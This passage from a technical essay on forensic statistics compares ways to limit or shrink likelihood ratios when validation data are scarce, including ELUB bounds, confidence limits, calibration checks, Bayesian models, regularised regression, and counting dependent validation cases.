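With 1,000 men, 900 singletons and 40 doubletons, this comes to 11,250, close to Brenner's 10,000. The two methods agree well when nearly all haplotypes in the database are singletons or doubletons and singletons are much more common than doubletons, which is typical of real databases.

Neither formula works for a very small database. If ten men all have different haplotypes, κ is 1 and d is 0, and both formulas give an infinite LR. The same would happen with scores from a voice comparison or an AI test, because two cases almost never have exactly the same score, so every case would be a singleton. Brenner's reply to the counting rule therefore does not show that ELUB caps are too low for such tests. He could raise the LR only because he could use repeated haplotypes to estimate how much of the population the common types account for.

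A database of unrelated men also cannot account for the suspect's male-line relatives. *How convincing is a matching Y-chromosome profile?* stresses that a Y-chromosome match differs from a match on other chromosomes because the Y chromosome does not undergo recombination, the reshuffling that other chromosomes go through. Brothers, uncles and cousins in the male line usually share a haplotype unless it has mutated. If H2 is that the suspect's brother left the stain, the LR is close to 1, whatever the size of the database.

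### Confidence limits on the false alarm rate

Some analysts report a lower LR than the counting rule allows. *The Influence of Relatives on the Efficiency and Error Rate* describes a procedure for familial searching, in which police search a DNA database for close relatives of an unknown offender. The procedure estimates the Y-chromosome LR as the inverse of an upper confidence limit on the haplotype's frequency. For a haplotype absent from a database of 1,000 men, a 95% limit gives an LR of about 334. Three reasonable methods give LRs of roughly 334, 1,000 and 10,000 for the same match.

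The confidence limit is easy to derive for any test. Suppose a laboratory has 14 H2 cases and none of them causes a false alarm. If the true false alarm rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1−p)^14. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which the chance falls to 5%. For n2 cases we solve (1−p)^n2 = 0.05 and get

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n2).

For 14 cases the limit is 19%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the limit is roughly 3/n2 unless n2 is very small.

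If every H1 case exceeds the threshold, we can provisionally take the hit rate as 1. The LR for the result "the score is above the threshold" is the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate, so with 14 H2 cases it is at least 1/0.19, or about 5. The ELUB cap for 14 completely separated cases per group is 14. The following table compares this lower bound with the ELUB cap for other group sizes. The two groups are equal in size, and ELUB adds one imagined error to each.

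| H2 cases, no false alarms | 95% upper limit on the false alarm rate | LR supported at 95% confidence | ELUB cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 3.9 | 10 |
| 14 | 19% | 5.2 | 14 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10.5 | 30 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 34 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 334 | 1,000 |

An ELUB cap therefore corresponds to a confidence level below 95%, about 65% with 14 cases per group and approaching about 63% as the groups grow. To support an LR of 10 at 95% confidence, a laboratory needs 29 H2 cases without a false alarm, and for an LR of 100 it needs 299.

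An observed false alarm lowers both limits on the LR. If one of the 14 H2 cases exceeds the threshold, the 95% limit on the false alarm rate rises to about 30%, which supports an LR of 3.4. The ELUB cap drops to 7 if that case's LR is at least 7.

Assuming a hit rate of 1 is also a little generous, because 14 hits in 14 H1 cases show only that the hit rate is at least 81%, at 95% confidence. For 95% confidence in both rates together, the analyst can use a 97.5% limit for each, which gives a hit rate of at least 77%, a false alarm rate of at most 23% and an LR of at least 3.3.

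Morrison and Poh describe a similar practice for LRs from fitted curves. The expert calculates an interval for the LR and reports only the end closest to 1, so if a 90% interval starts at 100, the expert reports 100. This protects a defendant from a chance overstatement, but the expert knowingly reports less than the best estimate. The result also depends on the chosen confidence level. At 99% confidence, the 14 clean cases support an LR of 3.6 instead of 5.2.

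In DNA-VIEW's *Y-chromosomal and Mitochondrial Haplotypes* (2003), Brenner dismissed adding confidence intervals to the counting rule as "obviously unnecessary". There is a good argument for his view. A juror needs the probability that this particular suspect would match if he were innocent, and that probability can already include our uncertainty about the frequency. For a test with 14 H2 cases, it is 1 in 15, by the same argument that supports adding one imagined error. A juror who uses 1 in 5 instead will, on average, give the evidence too little weight.

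But an average over all laboratories does little to protect a defendant whose laboratory happens to have a poor test and a lucky validation set. It seems reasonable to use ELUB when the aim is a fair summary of the evidence, and a confidence limit when the question is what the validation study has established. An expert who reports a cap of 14 should not let a court believe that the study has shown the LR to be at least 14.

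Another weakness of confidence limits is that they apply to the whole group of scores above the threshold, while the case under investigation has one particular score. With the two normal curves from earlier, scores above 0.5 are about ten times as common under H1 as under H2, but a score of exactly 0.5 has an LR of only 2.7. A limit calculated for the group can therefore overstate the strength of the evidence when the score is barely above the threshold.

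The formula also assumes that the analyst did not pick the test because it had caused no false alarms. Suppose researchers try twenty different probes for a hidden objective on 14 clean controls, and each probe has a true false alarm rate of 19%. If the probes err independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them causes no false alarms. If the researchers keep that probe and apply the formula to the same 14 controls, the stated 95% confidence does not hold.

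### The likelihood ratio of a likelihood ratio

So far the limits have come mostly from the number of cases. A laboratory can also check the LRs themselves. Suppose an LR system outputs 20 for some cases. If that number is correct, an output of 20 should turn up twenty times as often among H1 cases as among H2 cases. In other words, if we treat the output as a new piece of evidence and calculate its LR, we should get 20 again. Hannig and Iyer (2021), in *Testing for calibration discrepancy of reported likelihood ratios in forensic science*, write this as

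g(r) / f(r) = r for every r,

where g(r) is the height of the curve of LRs from H1 cases at the value r, and f(r) is the height of the curve of LRs from H2 cases. A system with this property is well calibrated.

Correct LRs have this property because every set of measurements with an LR of 20 is, by definition, twenty times as probable under H1 as under H2. The total probability of all these sets is therefore also twenty times as high under H1 as under H2.

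A system can separate the two groups very well and still fail this test. If we square every LR, the cases stay in the same order and each LR still supports the same hypothesis, but an LR of 20 becomes 400. In the earlier example with two normal curves, the unlucky sample gave a score of 2 an LR of 403, but the LR of that output is only 55.

The property implies, without any fitted curves, that the average LR of a well-calibrated system among H2 cases is exactly 1. So in the long run, no more than 1 in 100 H2 cases can have an LR of 100 or more, and no more than one in a million can have an LR of a million or more. Forensic scientists often use the average as a quick check, but Hannig and Iyer warn that it can miss poor calibration, because the LRs of H2 cases vary so widely that the sample average is unreliable.

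In the example with the two normal curves, half of the average comes from H2 cases with LRs above 7.4, but only 2.3% of H2 cases have LRs that large. A laboratory with ten H2 cases has only about a 21% chance of including even one of them, so its average will usually be well below 1 even if the system is perfect. A system that overstates its large LRs can produce an average that looks just as harmless.

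A more direct check compares the two curves at each value of the LR. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *lir.algorithms package* does this with a measure called LLR-overestimation, the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the system's LR to the LR that the validation cases support at that value. A result of 0 means the two LRs agree, and +1 means the system's LR is ten times too high. For the output of 403 that should have been 55, the overestimation is 0.87. The function estimates the curves by smoothing the validation LRs and can add an interval by generating 1,000 alternative curves compatible with the data.

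Hannig and Iyer also give intervals, because earlier measures of calibration left it unclear whether a discrepancy was real or due to chance. This kind of check needs a lot of data. Klomp compared three measures of calibration on several data sets. One, which she based on the same kind of alternative curves, did about as well as devPAV, an established measure, but did not work on the smaller data sets. devPAV gave stable results across data sets of different sizes. The third measure, the part of the log-likelihood-ratio cost that comes from poor calibration, was best at distinguishing well-calibrated systems from badly calibrated ones, but its values varied among well-calibrated systems. These measures assess a system as a whole, so none of them gives an LR at which an expert should stop.

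Calibration is a stricter requirement than ELUB's. For thresholds above 1, ELUB requires only that LRs of θ *or more* be over θ times as common among H1 cases as among H2 cases. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 cases in each group. The system gives an LR of 50 to 910 H1 cases and no H2 cases, and an LR of 9 to 90 H1 cases and 30 H2 cases. The other H2 cases all have LRs below 1. The ELUB cap is 50, the highest LR the system produces, so the expert may report the LRs of 9 unchanged. But these are only three times as common among H1 cases as among H2 cases, so the correct value is about 3. ELUB misses this error because it counts the LRs of 50 together with the LRs of 9, whereas a check at each value would find it.

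### Invariance Verification

Invariance Verification is a newer method for setting lower and upper bounds. "Invariance" presumably means that taking the LR of an LR leaves it unchanged. The Netherlands Forensic Institute credits the method to Ivo Alberink and colleagues in its *lir.algorithms.invariance_bounds* module, and lists their 2025 paper, *A transparent method to determine limit values for likelihood ratio systems*, as submitted for publication.

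The function takes the LRs of the validation cases and their true answers. It calculates two "delta functions", one for each bound, at a series of possible limits, and returns the two bounds along with the delta values so that the analyst can plot them. By default it works to an accuracy of 0.001 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or about 0.2% in the LR itself, and it cuts off LRs beyond 10^20 in either direction before it starts. The software then applies the bounds in the same way as ELUB.

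The documentation does not define the delta functions or state the rule that turns them into bounds. That rule matters a great deal for a laboratory with few cases. One possible rule would stop at the first LR that the data contradict. With ten completely separated cases per group, no H2 case has a large LR, so the data would not contradict even an LR of three million and there would be no cap. A stricter rule would allow only LRs that the data show, at 95% confidence, are not overstated. With ten H2 cases and no assumption about the shape of the curves, such a rule could not allow an LR above about 4, because the false alarm rate could still be as high as 26%.

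ELUB's cap of 10 lies between these two. Before relying on Invariance Verification, a laboratory could run the function on ten invented cases per group, with every H1 case far above every H2 case, and check whether the upper bound is near 4, near 10 or in the millions.

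## Shrinking likelihood ratios instead of cutting them off

ELUB leaves an LR unchanged if it falls within the bounds and replaces it with the nearest bound if it doesn't. This is one form of shrinkage, which means pulling reported LRs towards 1 when data are few. Other forms are gradual, adjusting modest LRs slightly and extreme LRs more. Morrison and Poh tested two of these gradual methods against ELUB. Under a third proposal, the judge or juror who hears the expert works out an LR from the results of the validation study.

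### Averaging over the possible curves

Laboratories usually estimate the means and variances of the two score curves from their validation cases, then calculate the LR as if those estimates were exact. Brümmer and Swart (2014), in *Bayesian calibration for forensic evidence reporting*, call the result the "plugin" LR. They instead weight every pair of curves that could have produced the validation scores by how plausible those scores make the pair. They then average the heights of the H1 curves and the H2 curves separately and take the ratio of the two averages as the LR.

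The averaging must come before the division. Suppose that a range of high scores has a probability of 0.5 under H1. Under H2 its probability is either one in a hundred or one in a million, and the data make these equally plausible. The plug-in LR is 50 in the first case and 500,000 in the second. The average H2 probability is about one in 200, so the correct LR is about 100. Averaging the two LRs would give about 250,000, and averaging their logarithms would give 5,000. The correct LR is close to the lower one because, if a score in this range occurred under H2, the one-in-a-hundred probability would almost certainly be the right one.

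When the curves are normal, their average is exactly a t distribution. It is bell-shaped like the normal curve but has thicker tails, because the average includes some wide curves, which supply nearly all of its height far from the centre. As data accumulate, the wide curves become implausible and the t distribution approaches the normal.

The analyst also has to choose a prior, which says how plausible each curve was before the data came in. Morrison and Poh use Jeffreys priors, a standard choice for an analyst who wants to assume as little as possible. With n cases in each group, their method multiplies the estimated variance by (n+1)/(n−1) and uses t distributions with 2n−2 degrees of freedom, the number that sets the thickness of the tails. In the earlier example, with ten cases per group, estimated means of −1 and +1 and an estimated variance of 1, the LR at score x works out as

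LR = [(22 + (x+1)²) / (22 + (x−1)²)]^9.5.

At a score of 5, this method gives a likelihood ratio of 56, compared with 22,000 from the normal curves. With a hundred cases per group, it gives about 6,200.

The LR from this formula peaks at about 56 near a score of 4.8, then falls to 23 at a score of 10 and 6 at a score of 20. At very high scores, both curves have such thick tails that the distance between their means hardly affects the LR. Morrison and Poh count the fall as a defect, since a higher score should never mean weaker support for H1. They gave both curves the same variance to reduce the problem, but some of their fitted functions still reversed direction.

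Brümmer and Swart tested the method on scores from a speaker recognition system. They drew small databases of three or ten speakers, with three recordings of each, and averaged the results over 1,000 random selections. With three speakers, which gave 9 same-speaker and 27 different-speaker scores, decisions based on the Bayesian LRs had clearly lower error rates than those based on plug-in LRs. The gap narrowed with ten speakers. The plug-in LRs were overconfident when data were scarce, while the Bayesian LRs moved closer to 1.

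### Logistic regression with pseudo-data

Logistic regression does without the two curves and fits the straight line

ln LR = a + bx

directly, choosing a and b to make the known answers of the validation cases as probable as possible. According to *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026), speaker recognition researchers established the method and a variety of forensic disciplines now use it, though suitable data remain hard to get. It doesn't need the scores to follow normal curves.

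The ordinary version fails when there is complete separation. A steeper line always makes the known answers more probable, so the best slope is infinite. In practice, the program stops after some number of steps and returns a steep slope that depends mostly on when it stopped.

Morrison and Poh avoid this by adding pseudo-data, invented cases that reduce the slope. At the score of every real case they place two pseudo-cases, one labelled H1 and one labelled H2, each with a small weight. The weights add up to κ, which they set at 5 (this is not Brenner's κ, the share of singletons). With ten real cases per group there are forty pseudo-cases, so each has a weight of 1/8. A real H1 case has a weight of 1, so the total weight at its score is 1.25, of which 1.125, or 90%, is labelled H1. A line that implied near-certainty at that score would fit the other 10% very badly.

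The effect is easiest to see if all the H1 cases share one score and all the H2 cases share another. The fitted LR at the H1 score is then 0.9/0.1 = 9. For n cases in each group, the same reasoning gives

LR = 1 + 4n/κ.

With κ = 5 and 100 cases per group, this is 81. These values are close to the ELUB caps of 10 and 100, although the two methods have little in common.

The weakness is that somebody has to choose κ. Morrison and Poh chose 5 after some preliminary simulations and acknowledged that the choice was essentially arbitrary. They later thought it might shrink LRs too much and suggested 2 or 1 for future work. But with ten cases per group, those values would raise the LR in the simple example from 9 to 21 or 41. Under the ranking argument for ELUB, ranking above all ten H2 cases can by itself support an LR of at most 11, so 5 looks like the better choice for a laboratory with so few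 cases.

Choosing the amount of shrinkage from the data can lead to poor calibration, and good calibration is essential for an LR. *Think before you shrink* (2023) examined logistic regression in small samples, including a standard method that sets the amount of shrinkage by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back some cases and tests the fitted model on them. The method predicted well but was poorly calibrated.

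The table below shows the result of each method for the example with ten cases per group. The results assume that the sample has the true means and variance and, for the regression, that the scores follow the true curves.

| Score | No shrinkage | Bayesian model | Regularised regression (κ = 5) | ELUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 55 | 17 | 9.5 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 22,000 | 56 | 280 | 5.8 |
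| 10 | 485 million | 23 | 78,000 | 5.8 |

The pseudo-data make the line less steep, but it still rises without limit. A score of 10 would be extraordinary in this example, but a faulty recording or an unusual case could produce one, and the expert would then report an LR of 78,000 based on twenty cases. An analyst who also wants to limit the LR can apply ELUB to the output of the regularised regression.

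### Results on simulated cases

Morrison and Poh compared the methods on scores drawn from two normal distributions, each with a variance of 1. The means were either 2 or 4 apart, and each group had either 10 or 100 cases. They generated 1,000 training sets for each of the four combinations and fitted three models to every set: the unshrunk normal model (linear discriminant analysis), the Bayesian model and regularised regression. They also applied ELUB to the LRs from the unshrunk model. Because they had chosen the distributions, they knew the correct LR for every score.

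With ten cases per group and means 2 apart, the Bayesian LRs varied less than the unshrunk ones and were usually closer to 1 than the correct values. They still overstated the evidence in a substantial share of the training sets, whereas regularised regression almost never did. ELUB was clearly more conservative than the unshrunk and Bayesian models.

Moving the means 4 apart doubled the correct slope. The slopes of the unshrunk and Bayesian models rose with it, but with ten cases per group the ELUB bounds and the regression slopes increased only a little. Those increases were too small, since the groups really were further apart. But a laboratory with a single small sample can't tell whether a wide gap is real or due to chance, and Morrison and Poh suggest that such caution may be desirable.

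They then scored each method on 1,000 new cases from each group. One measure was the typical distance between the logarithms of the calculated and correct LRs. The other was the log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr), which needs only the true answers and so also works on real data:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over H1 cases + average of log₂(1 + LR) over H2 cases].

A perfect system scores 0, and a system that always outputs an LR of 1 scores 1. An H2 case adds 0.014 to the sum for the second average if its LR is 1/100, 1.6 if its LR is 2, and 6.7 if its LR is 100.

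The Bayesian model was the best or close to it in all four combinations on both measures. With a hundred cases per group, the unshrunk model did about as well. Regularised regression was generally less accurate than the Bayesian model, and ELUB was usually the worst.

ELUB's poor performance follows partly from the formula. With ten cases per group, its upper bound can't exceed 10, so even a correct answer at the bound receives a penalty of log₂(1.1), or 0.14. Its Cllr therefore can't be lower than 0.14, however well the scores separate the groups. With a hundred cases per group, this minimum falls to 0.014.

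The scores in the simulation also followed normal curves of equal variance, as the unshrunk and Bayesian models assume. A real laboratory can't be certain of this, and much of the case for a cap is that the assumption may fail in the tails. Because the assumption always holds in the simulation, the results can show the harm a cap does but not its benefit when the curves have a different shape.

### The two sisters

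One of the real data sets was as small as the simulated ones. It came from a forensic case in which a voice on a mobile telephone recording belonged to one of two sisters. Both cooperated, and the investigators made five recordings of each on the telephone used for the disputed recording. They reduced the measurements of each recording to one number. Morrison and Poh defined H1 as the elder sister speaking and H2 as the younger sister speaking. To test a known recording, they left it out and fitted the model to the other nine.

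| Method | Elder sister's recordings | Younger sister's recordings | Disputed recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 2 × 10^8 to 3 × 10^40 | 5 × 10^−40 to 3 × 10^−20 | 6 × 10^−19 |
| Bayesian model | 25 to 4,876 | 1/1,738 to 1/300 | 1/2,439 |
| ELUB | 5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Regularised regression | 1.6 to 9.6 | 1/26.6 to 1/2.0 | 1/4.6 |

All four methods assigned the ten known recordings to the right sister and favoured the younger sister as the speaker in the disputed one, but the strength of that support differed enormously. If the two sisters were equally likely speakers beforehand, ELUB and regularised regression gave a probability of about 82 or 83% that it was the younger, and the Bayesian model gave 99.96%. The unshrunk model favoured her by more than 10^18 to 1, which Morrison and Poh say would be hard to justify with any realistic amount of data.

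They also doubt that five recordings per sister can support the Bayesian values. An earlier publication on the case had given even larger ones, because of what they now believe was an error in the formula for the pooled variance. The younger sister's most extreme recording shows the method's other defect. The unshrunk model gave it the strongest LR in her favour, 5 × 10^−40, but the Bayesian model gave it only 1/567, which is weaker than the 1/1,738 it gave to a less extreme recording. (Each value came from a slightly different fit, so the comparison is not exact.)

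ELUB gave 5 because the two sets of recordings, with five cases each, separated completely. Regularised regression gave values of the same order, as we would expect from the formula 1 + 4n/κ, which also gives 5 when n and κ are both 5. But the case can't show which method was right, because nobody knows the correct LR for the disputed recording, and ten recordings without an error are compatible with almost any of these values.

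### Voices, faces and glass

The other data sets were much larger. Two voice comparison systems each gave 111 same-speaker and 9,720 different-speaker scores from 61 speakers. Two face comparison systems each gave 600 same-face and 40,000 different-face scores. Laboratory staff had measured ten trace elements in glass fragments collected over a decade of casework, and fragments from 320 sources provided the glass scores. About 80% of the different-source glass scores were too small for the software to represent, and the last row of the table leaves them out. The table gives the Cllr of each method, with ordinary logistic regression in the last column.

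| Scores | No shrinkage | Bayesian model | ELUB | Regularised regression | Ordinary regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice, mixture model | 0.410 | 0.413 | 0.412 | 0.430 | 0.413 |
| Voice, i-vector system | 0.357 | 0.374 | 0.361 | 0.290 | 0.261 |
| Face, mixture model | 0.220 | 0.215 | 0.206 | 0.181 | 0.169 |
| Face, neural network | 0.167 | 0.159 | 0.143 | 0.115 | 0.104 |
| Glass | 0.391 | 0.413 | 0.389 | 0.104 | 0.021 |

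Only comparisons within a row mean much. *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* reviewed 136 publications on LR systems, of which 80 reported a Cllr, and found no clear pattern in what counts as a good value. In speaker recognition, the values ranged from 0.0002 to 0.98 and seemed to depend heavily on the data set.

The scores followed normal curves of equal variance only in the first row, where the unshrunk model was best by a small margin. On the face data, the badly fitting normal curves produced some LRs above 10,000 or below 1/10,000. ELUB cut these off, which lowered the Cllr from 0.220 to 0.206 for one system and from 0.167 to 0.143 for the other. The simulation could not have shown this benefit. On the i-vector voice data, however, ELUB did slightly worse than the unshrunk model, and on glass it made almost no difference.

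On both face systems, ordinary regression, which has no shrinkage, beat ELUB by a wider margin than ELUB beat the unshrunk model, so replacing a model of the wrong shape helped more than capping its output. The glass data support this too. An earlier study fitted curves specially to the glass scores and then applied ELUB, which gave a Cllr of 0.009. On the same version of the data, which included the very small scores, ordinary regression reached 0.007 and ELUB on the unshrunk normal model 0.244. With hundreds of sources and well-fitting curves, a cap worsens Cllr very little.

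Regularised regression was less accurate than ordinary regression in every row, and on glass its Cllr was five times that of ordinary regression. This is probably because the different-source glass scores extended to about −300, while the same-source scores lay close together. Half the pseudo-cases at those distant scores had the same-source label, and a line can fit them only by becoming much flatter. Morrison and Poh first blamed the form of their regularisation, but in a postscript they decided that the practical error was using too much of it. They did not rerun the analysis with a smaller κ, because they advise others to fix κ before seeing the data and not change it afterwards.

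They nevertheless recommend regularised regression in general. For small samples, they argue that its LRs "would seem defensible given the amount of training data" and do not stop abruptly at a bound. That is a judgement about which values are plausible, and none of their experiments shows that regularised regression is more accurate than ELUB on a small set of real cases. The sisters' recordings can't settle the question, and every other real set had more than a hundred H1 cases.

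### Is the cap too abrupt and too strict?

Morrison and Poh object to what they call ELUB's "cliff-edge effect", because a score far beyond the bound should presumably count for more than one just past it. In the example with ten cases per group, every score above 0.88 gets an LR of 5.8, so about 55% of true matches (H1 cases) receive the same LR, however far above 0.88 they score.

But few if any of the ten H2 cases score that high, so any difference between these LRs must come from the assumed shape of the curves. A method that levels off gradually, such as the S-shaped function Morrison and Poh mention as a possibility, would look more natural but would need the same kind of assumption. The smooth methods also alter LRs in the middle of the range, where the data are most informative. At a score of 0.5, regularised regression lowers a correct LR of 2.7 to 1.8, whereas ELUB leaves it unchanged.

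The complaint that ELUB is too conservative is stronger, because the simulations show a loss of accuracy. The usual reply is that an overstated LR can do more harm than an understated one, and Morrison and Poh accept that a forensic scientist might reasonably give up some accuracy for this reason. Cllr does not reflect this difference in harm, since it penalises misleading support for H1 and for H2 equally. Morrison and Poh would like a measure that does, but they have not developed one, partly because it would be easy to design one that favoured its designer's preferred method.

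A cap can improve results even by Cllr, if large errors are not extremely rare. Suppose a system gives every H1 case an LR of 22,000, and a cap reduces this to 10. The cap adds 0.14 to the average penalty for H1 cases. If the system also gives an LR of 22,000 to an occasional H2 case, the cap reduces the penalty for that case from 14.4 to 3.5. The two effects balance when about one H2 case in 80 has such an LR. At that rate, a laboratory with ten H2 cases would see no such error 88% of the time, so seeing none can't show that the cap does more harm than good. If misleading support for H1 counted ten times as heavily, the effects would balance at one case in 800.

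For a laboratory with ten cases per group, the cap therefore seems easier to defend than the simulations suggest. With several hundred cases and a model that visibly fits, the choice of method matters less, and ordinary regression may need little or no shrinkage. Morrison and Poh warn against trying several methods in a case and keeping the one with the best test results, because its lead may be due to chance.

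### Letting the recipient calculate the likelihood ratio

All of these corrections happen before the expert reports anything. Lund and Iyer (2022), in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*, object to the next step, in which a juror multiplies her own prior odds by the expert's LR. They argue that Bayes' rule relates one person's probabilities, so the juror needs her own LR. Her new evidence is the expert's report, and she must judge how probable that report would be under H1 and under H2.

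Lund and Iyer (2024) give an example in *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations*. A fingerprint examiner compares a print from a burglary with a suspect's and reports "identification" rather than "inconclusive" or "exclusion". A juror who knows nothing about his record assumes only that he has some skill, so that, for instance, he reports identifications more often when the prints match than when they don't. She treats all rates consistent with that assumption as equally plausible. Averaged over those rates, the probability of an identification is 8/15 if the prints match (H1) and 2/15 if they don't (H2), so her LR is 4.

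The examiner then shows her the results of a large study of fingerprint examiners.

| True answer | Identification | Inconclusive | Exclusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same finger (H1) | 3,663 | 1,856 | 450 | 5,969 |
| Different fingers (H2) | 6 | 455 | 3,622 | 4,083 |

Treating all rates as equally plausible has the same effect as adding one imagined case to each cell of the table. Her assumptions about his skill no longer matter with this much data, so her LR becomes

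LR = [(3,663 + 1) / (5,969 + 3)] / [(6 + 1) / (4,083 + 3)] ≈ 358.

Without the imagined cases, the ratio of the observed rates is 418, and her LR would approach that value if the study grew and its proportions stayed the same. With a tenth as many comparisons, her LR would be about 157, and with a hundredth, about 25. Lund and Iyer point out that no sample size can validate an unvalidated method.

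The single imagined false identification does the same work as the imagined error in ELUB. Suppose a test has only two outcomes, positive and negative, and gives the right answer for n cases in each group. A juror who starts with all rates equally plausible would calculate an LR of

[(n+1)/(n+2)] / [1/(n+2)] = n + 1.

With ten cases per group this is 11, the same as the ELUB cap with one imagined error in the group where it matters. If she instead used the Jeffreys prior for a rate, which adds half a case to each cell, her LR would be 2n + 1, or 21. The supposedly overcautious ELUB cap therefore matches the LR one open-minded recipient would reach from the counts alone, although another could reasonably reach an LR about twice as high.

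Validation counts can also change how an examiner's conclusion should be interpreted. In a study of cartridge cases that Lund and Iyer cite, examiners answered "inconclusive" in 11 of 1,090 comparisons from the same gun and in 735 of 2,180 from different guns. These rates give an inconclusive result an LR of about 1/33 for the same gun, so an answer that sounds neutral is evidence for different guns.

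The juror can treat the expert's reported LR like any other score, using mathematics similar to that of the Bayesian model above. In another example, an expert reports an LR of one billion without validation results. The juror has only vague expectations about the numbers such experts produce, and her own LR is about 2.

Lund and Iyer acknowledge that few jurors would carry out such calculations. They also stress that the starting assumptions in their examples are placeholders, so two careful jurors could reach different LRs from the same study. The simple table of counts also gives an identification from a barely legible print the same LR of 358 as one from a perfect print. Lund and Iyer recommend that experts publish a spreadsheet with a row for each validation test, including its circumstances and result, so that others can pick out the tests that resemble the case at hand. Using only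 those tests makes the comparison fairer but leaves fewer cases to count.

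## How many independent cases a validation set contains

Every limit described so far depends on a count of validation cases, and a laboratory can raise that count by comparing the same recordings in more combinations. Morrison and Poh describe a common design with ten speakers and two recordings of each. They compare each speaker's first recording with that speaker's second recording and with the second recordings of the other nine. The twenty recordings give 10 same-speaker scores and 90 different-speaker scores. Under complete separation, the ELUB upper bound is 83 if the analyst counts scores and 10 if she counts speakers.

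### Comparisons that share a speaker

Suppose one speaker has a voice that the program matches to almost anybody's. This speaker takes part in 18 of the 90 different-speaker comparisons, and all 18 may cause false alarms. If the laboratory recruits no such speaker, all 90 comparisons may look fine. The laboratory therefore has only ten chances to find such a voice, one per speaker, even though it has 90 scores.

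The ranking argument for one imagined error also fails when comparisons share speakers. It relies on a new H2 case being as likely as any validation case to have the highest score. The new case adds two speakers to the existing ten, and each of the twelve is equally likely to have the most confusable voice, so the chance that one of the new speakers has it is 2 in 12. In the worst case, every comparison that includes this voice outscores every comparison that doesn't, which gives the new comparison a 1 in 6 chance of beating all 90 old ones. Beating them can then support an LR of at most 6, whereas the formula for 90 independent cases would allow 91.

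Ten speakers can form five pairs if nobody appears twice, and adding one gives the 6. Counting speakers is therefore not the strictest option. The table below gives the upper bound for three ways of counting, assuming complete separation and one imagined error in each group.

| Validation set | Same-person and different-person scores | Counting scores | Counting people | Counting different-person pairs with nobody in common |
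|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten speakers, two recordings each | 10 and 90 | 83 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Voice set, 61 speakers | 111 and 9,720 | 9,634 | 61 | 30.5 |
| Face set, 200 people and 25 others | 600 and 40,000 | 39,934 | 200 | 26 |

The last two rows use the real voice and face data that Morrison and Poh analysed. In the face set, the 40,000 different-face scores came from comparing 200 people with the same 25 others, so at most 25 comparisons can be chosen without repeating a face. The lower bound changes much less. For the voice set, it goes from 1/112 to 1/61, because most speakers supplied only one or two same-speaker scores. Counting scores therefore mainly inflates the upper bound, which protects a defendant.

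The groups in these real sets overlapped, so their actual bounds would be lower than the table shows. But the count still matters because it determines the weight of the imagined error. Suppose that, at a threshold of 100, the voice system misses half of the same-speaker cases and gives 19 false alarms among the 9,720 different-speaker cases. If we count each score as a case, the imagined false alarm is one case in 9,721, the normalised Bayes error rate is about 0.71, and the threshold passes easily. If we keep the observed error rates but count each group as 61 cases, the imagined false alarm is one case in 62, the normalised Bayes error rate rises to 2.3, and the threshold fails.

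Morrison and Poh allow for this dependence in two of their methods. They use the number of speakers to set the width of the t distributions in the Bayesian model and the weight of the pseudo-data in the regularised regression. In their ELUB formula, however, they count every LR.

Drawing many overlapping groups from one collection can inflate the count further. *Revisiting the speaker discriminatory power of vowel formant frequencies* (2024) drew 150 random groups of ten speakers from its database. Each group contained 45 pairs, giving 6,750 comparisons in total. The grouping was useful for keeping identical twins out of the same group and checking whether results were consistent, but an analyst who set a cap from 6,750 cases would be counting the same voices many times.

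### The effective number of cases

Counting scores treats cases from the same speaker as unrelated, while counting speakers treats them as copies of each other. The truth is usually in between. If n cases fall into groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between two cases in the same group, the effective number of independent cases is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The denominator, called the design effect, is the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an average, because each case tends to vary with the m − 1 others in its group. For example, if 20 speakers supply five same-speaker comparisons each, n is 100 and m is 5. The effective number of cases is 100 if ρ is 0, about 33 if ρ is 0.5, and 20 if ρ is 1.

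Different-speaker comparisons need another version, because each one belongs to two speakers at once. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, give the variance of an error rate for comparisons of this kind. With G speakers and one comparison for every pair, their formula implies an effective number of

[G(G − 1)/2] / (1 + 2(G − 2)ρ),

where ρ is now the correlation between two comparisons that share one speaker. The 2(G − 2) appears because each comparison shares a speaker with that many others. For 61 speakers there are 1,830 pairs, which are worth about 143 independent ones if ρ is 0.1. This ρ cannot exceed 0.5, since both speakers contribute equally to the variation in a comparison and only one of them is shared. At 0.5 the effective number is G/2, the same as the number of pairs with nobody in common.

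When errors are rare, these formulas are only an approximate guide to a cap. They describe how much an observed error rate varies, but under complete separation we need the chance that a flawed system would produce no errors. That chance can differ between two systems with the same error rate and the same ρ. Suppose the true miss rate is 5% in the earlier example of 100 same-speaker comparisons. One system misses half of the comparisons for 10% of speakers and none for the rest. Another misses every comparison for 2.4% of speakers and 2.6% of the comparisons for the rest. In both, ρ is about 0.47, so the design effect gives about 35 effective cases and a 17% chance of seeing no misses. The actual chances are 13% for the first system and 4% for the second.

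A laboratory that has observed no errors can't estimate the correlation between errors. It could use the correlation between ordinary scores instead, but that may be a poor guide to whether extreme scores occur together.

Fogliato and colleagues deal with this by setting a minimum effective number of G for same-person comparisons and G/2, rounded down, for different-person ones. The analyst uses the minimum when there are too few observed errors to show how strong the dependence is. Suppose 50 people (G = 50) with five photographs each supply 30,625 different-person comparisons, none of which gives a false match. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the false match rate is 13% if these are treated as 25 independent comparisons, and about 0.013% if all 30,625 are treated as independent.

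In simulations with 50 people and five images each, intervals adjusted for dependence contained the true rate about as often as they should. Intervals that ignored the dependence were too narrow, and for different-person comparisons they became less reliable as the number of people grew. The dependence weakened as false matches became rarer, so the minimum is probably too strict for many good systems, but a laboratory with a small set and no errors can't tell whether its system is one of them.

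### Resampling whole sources

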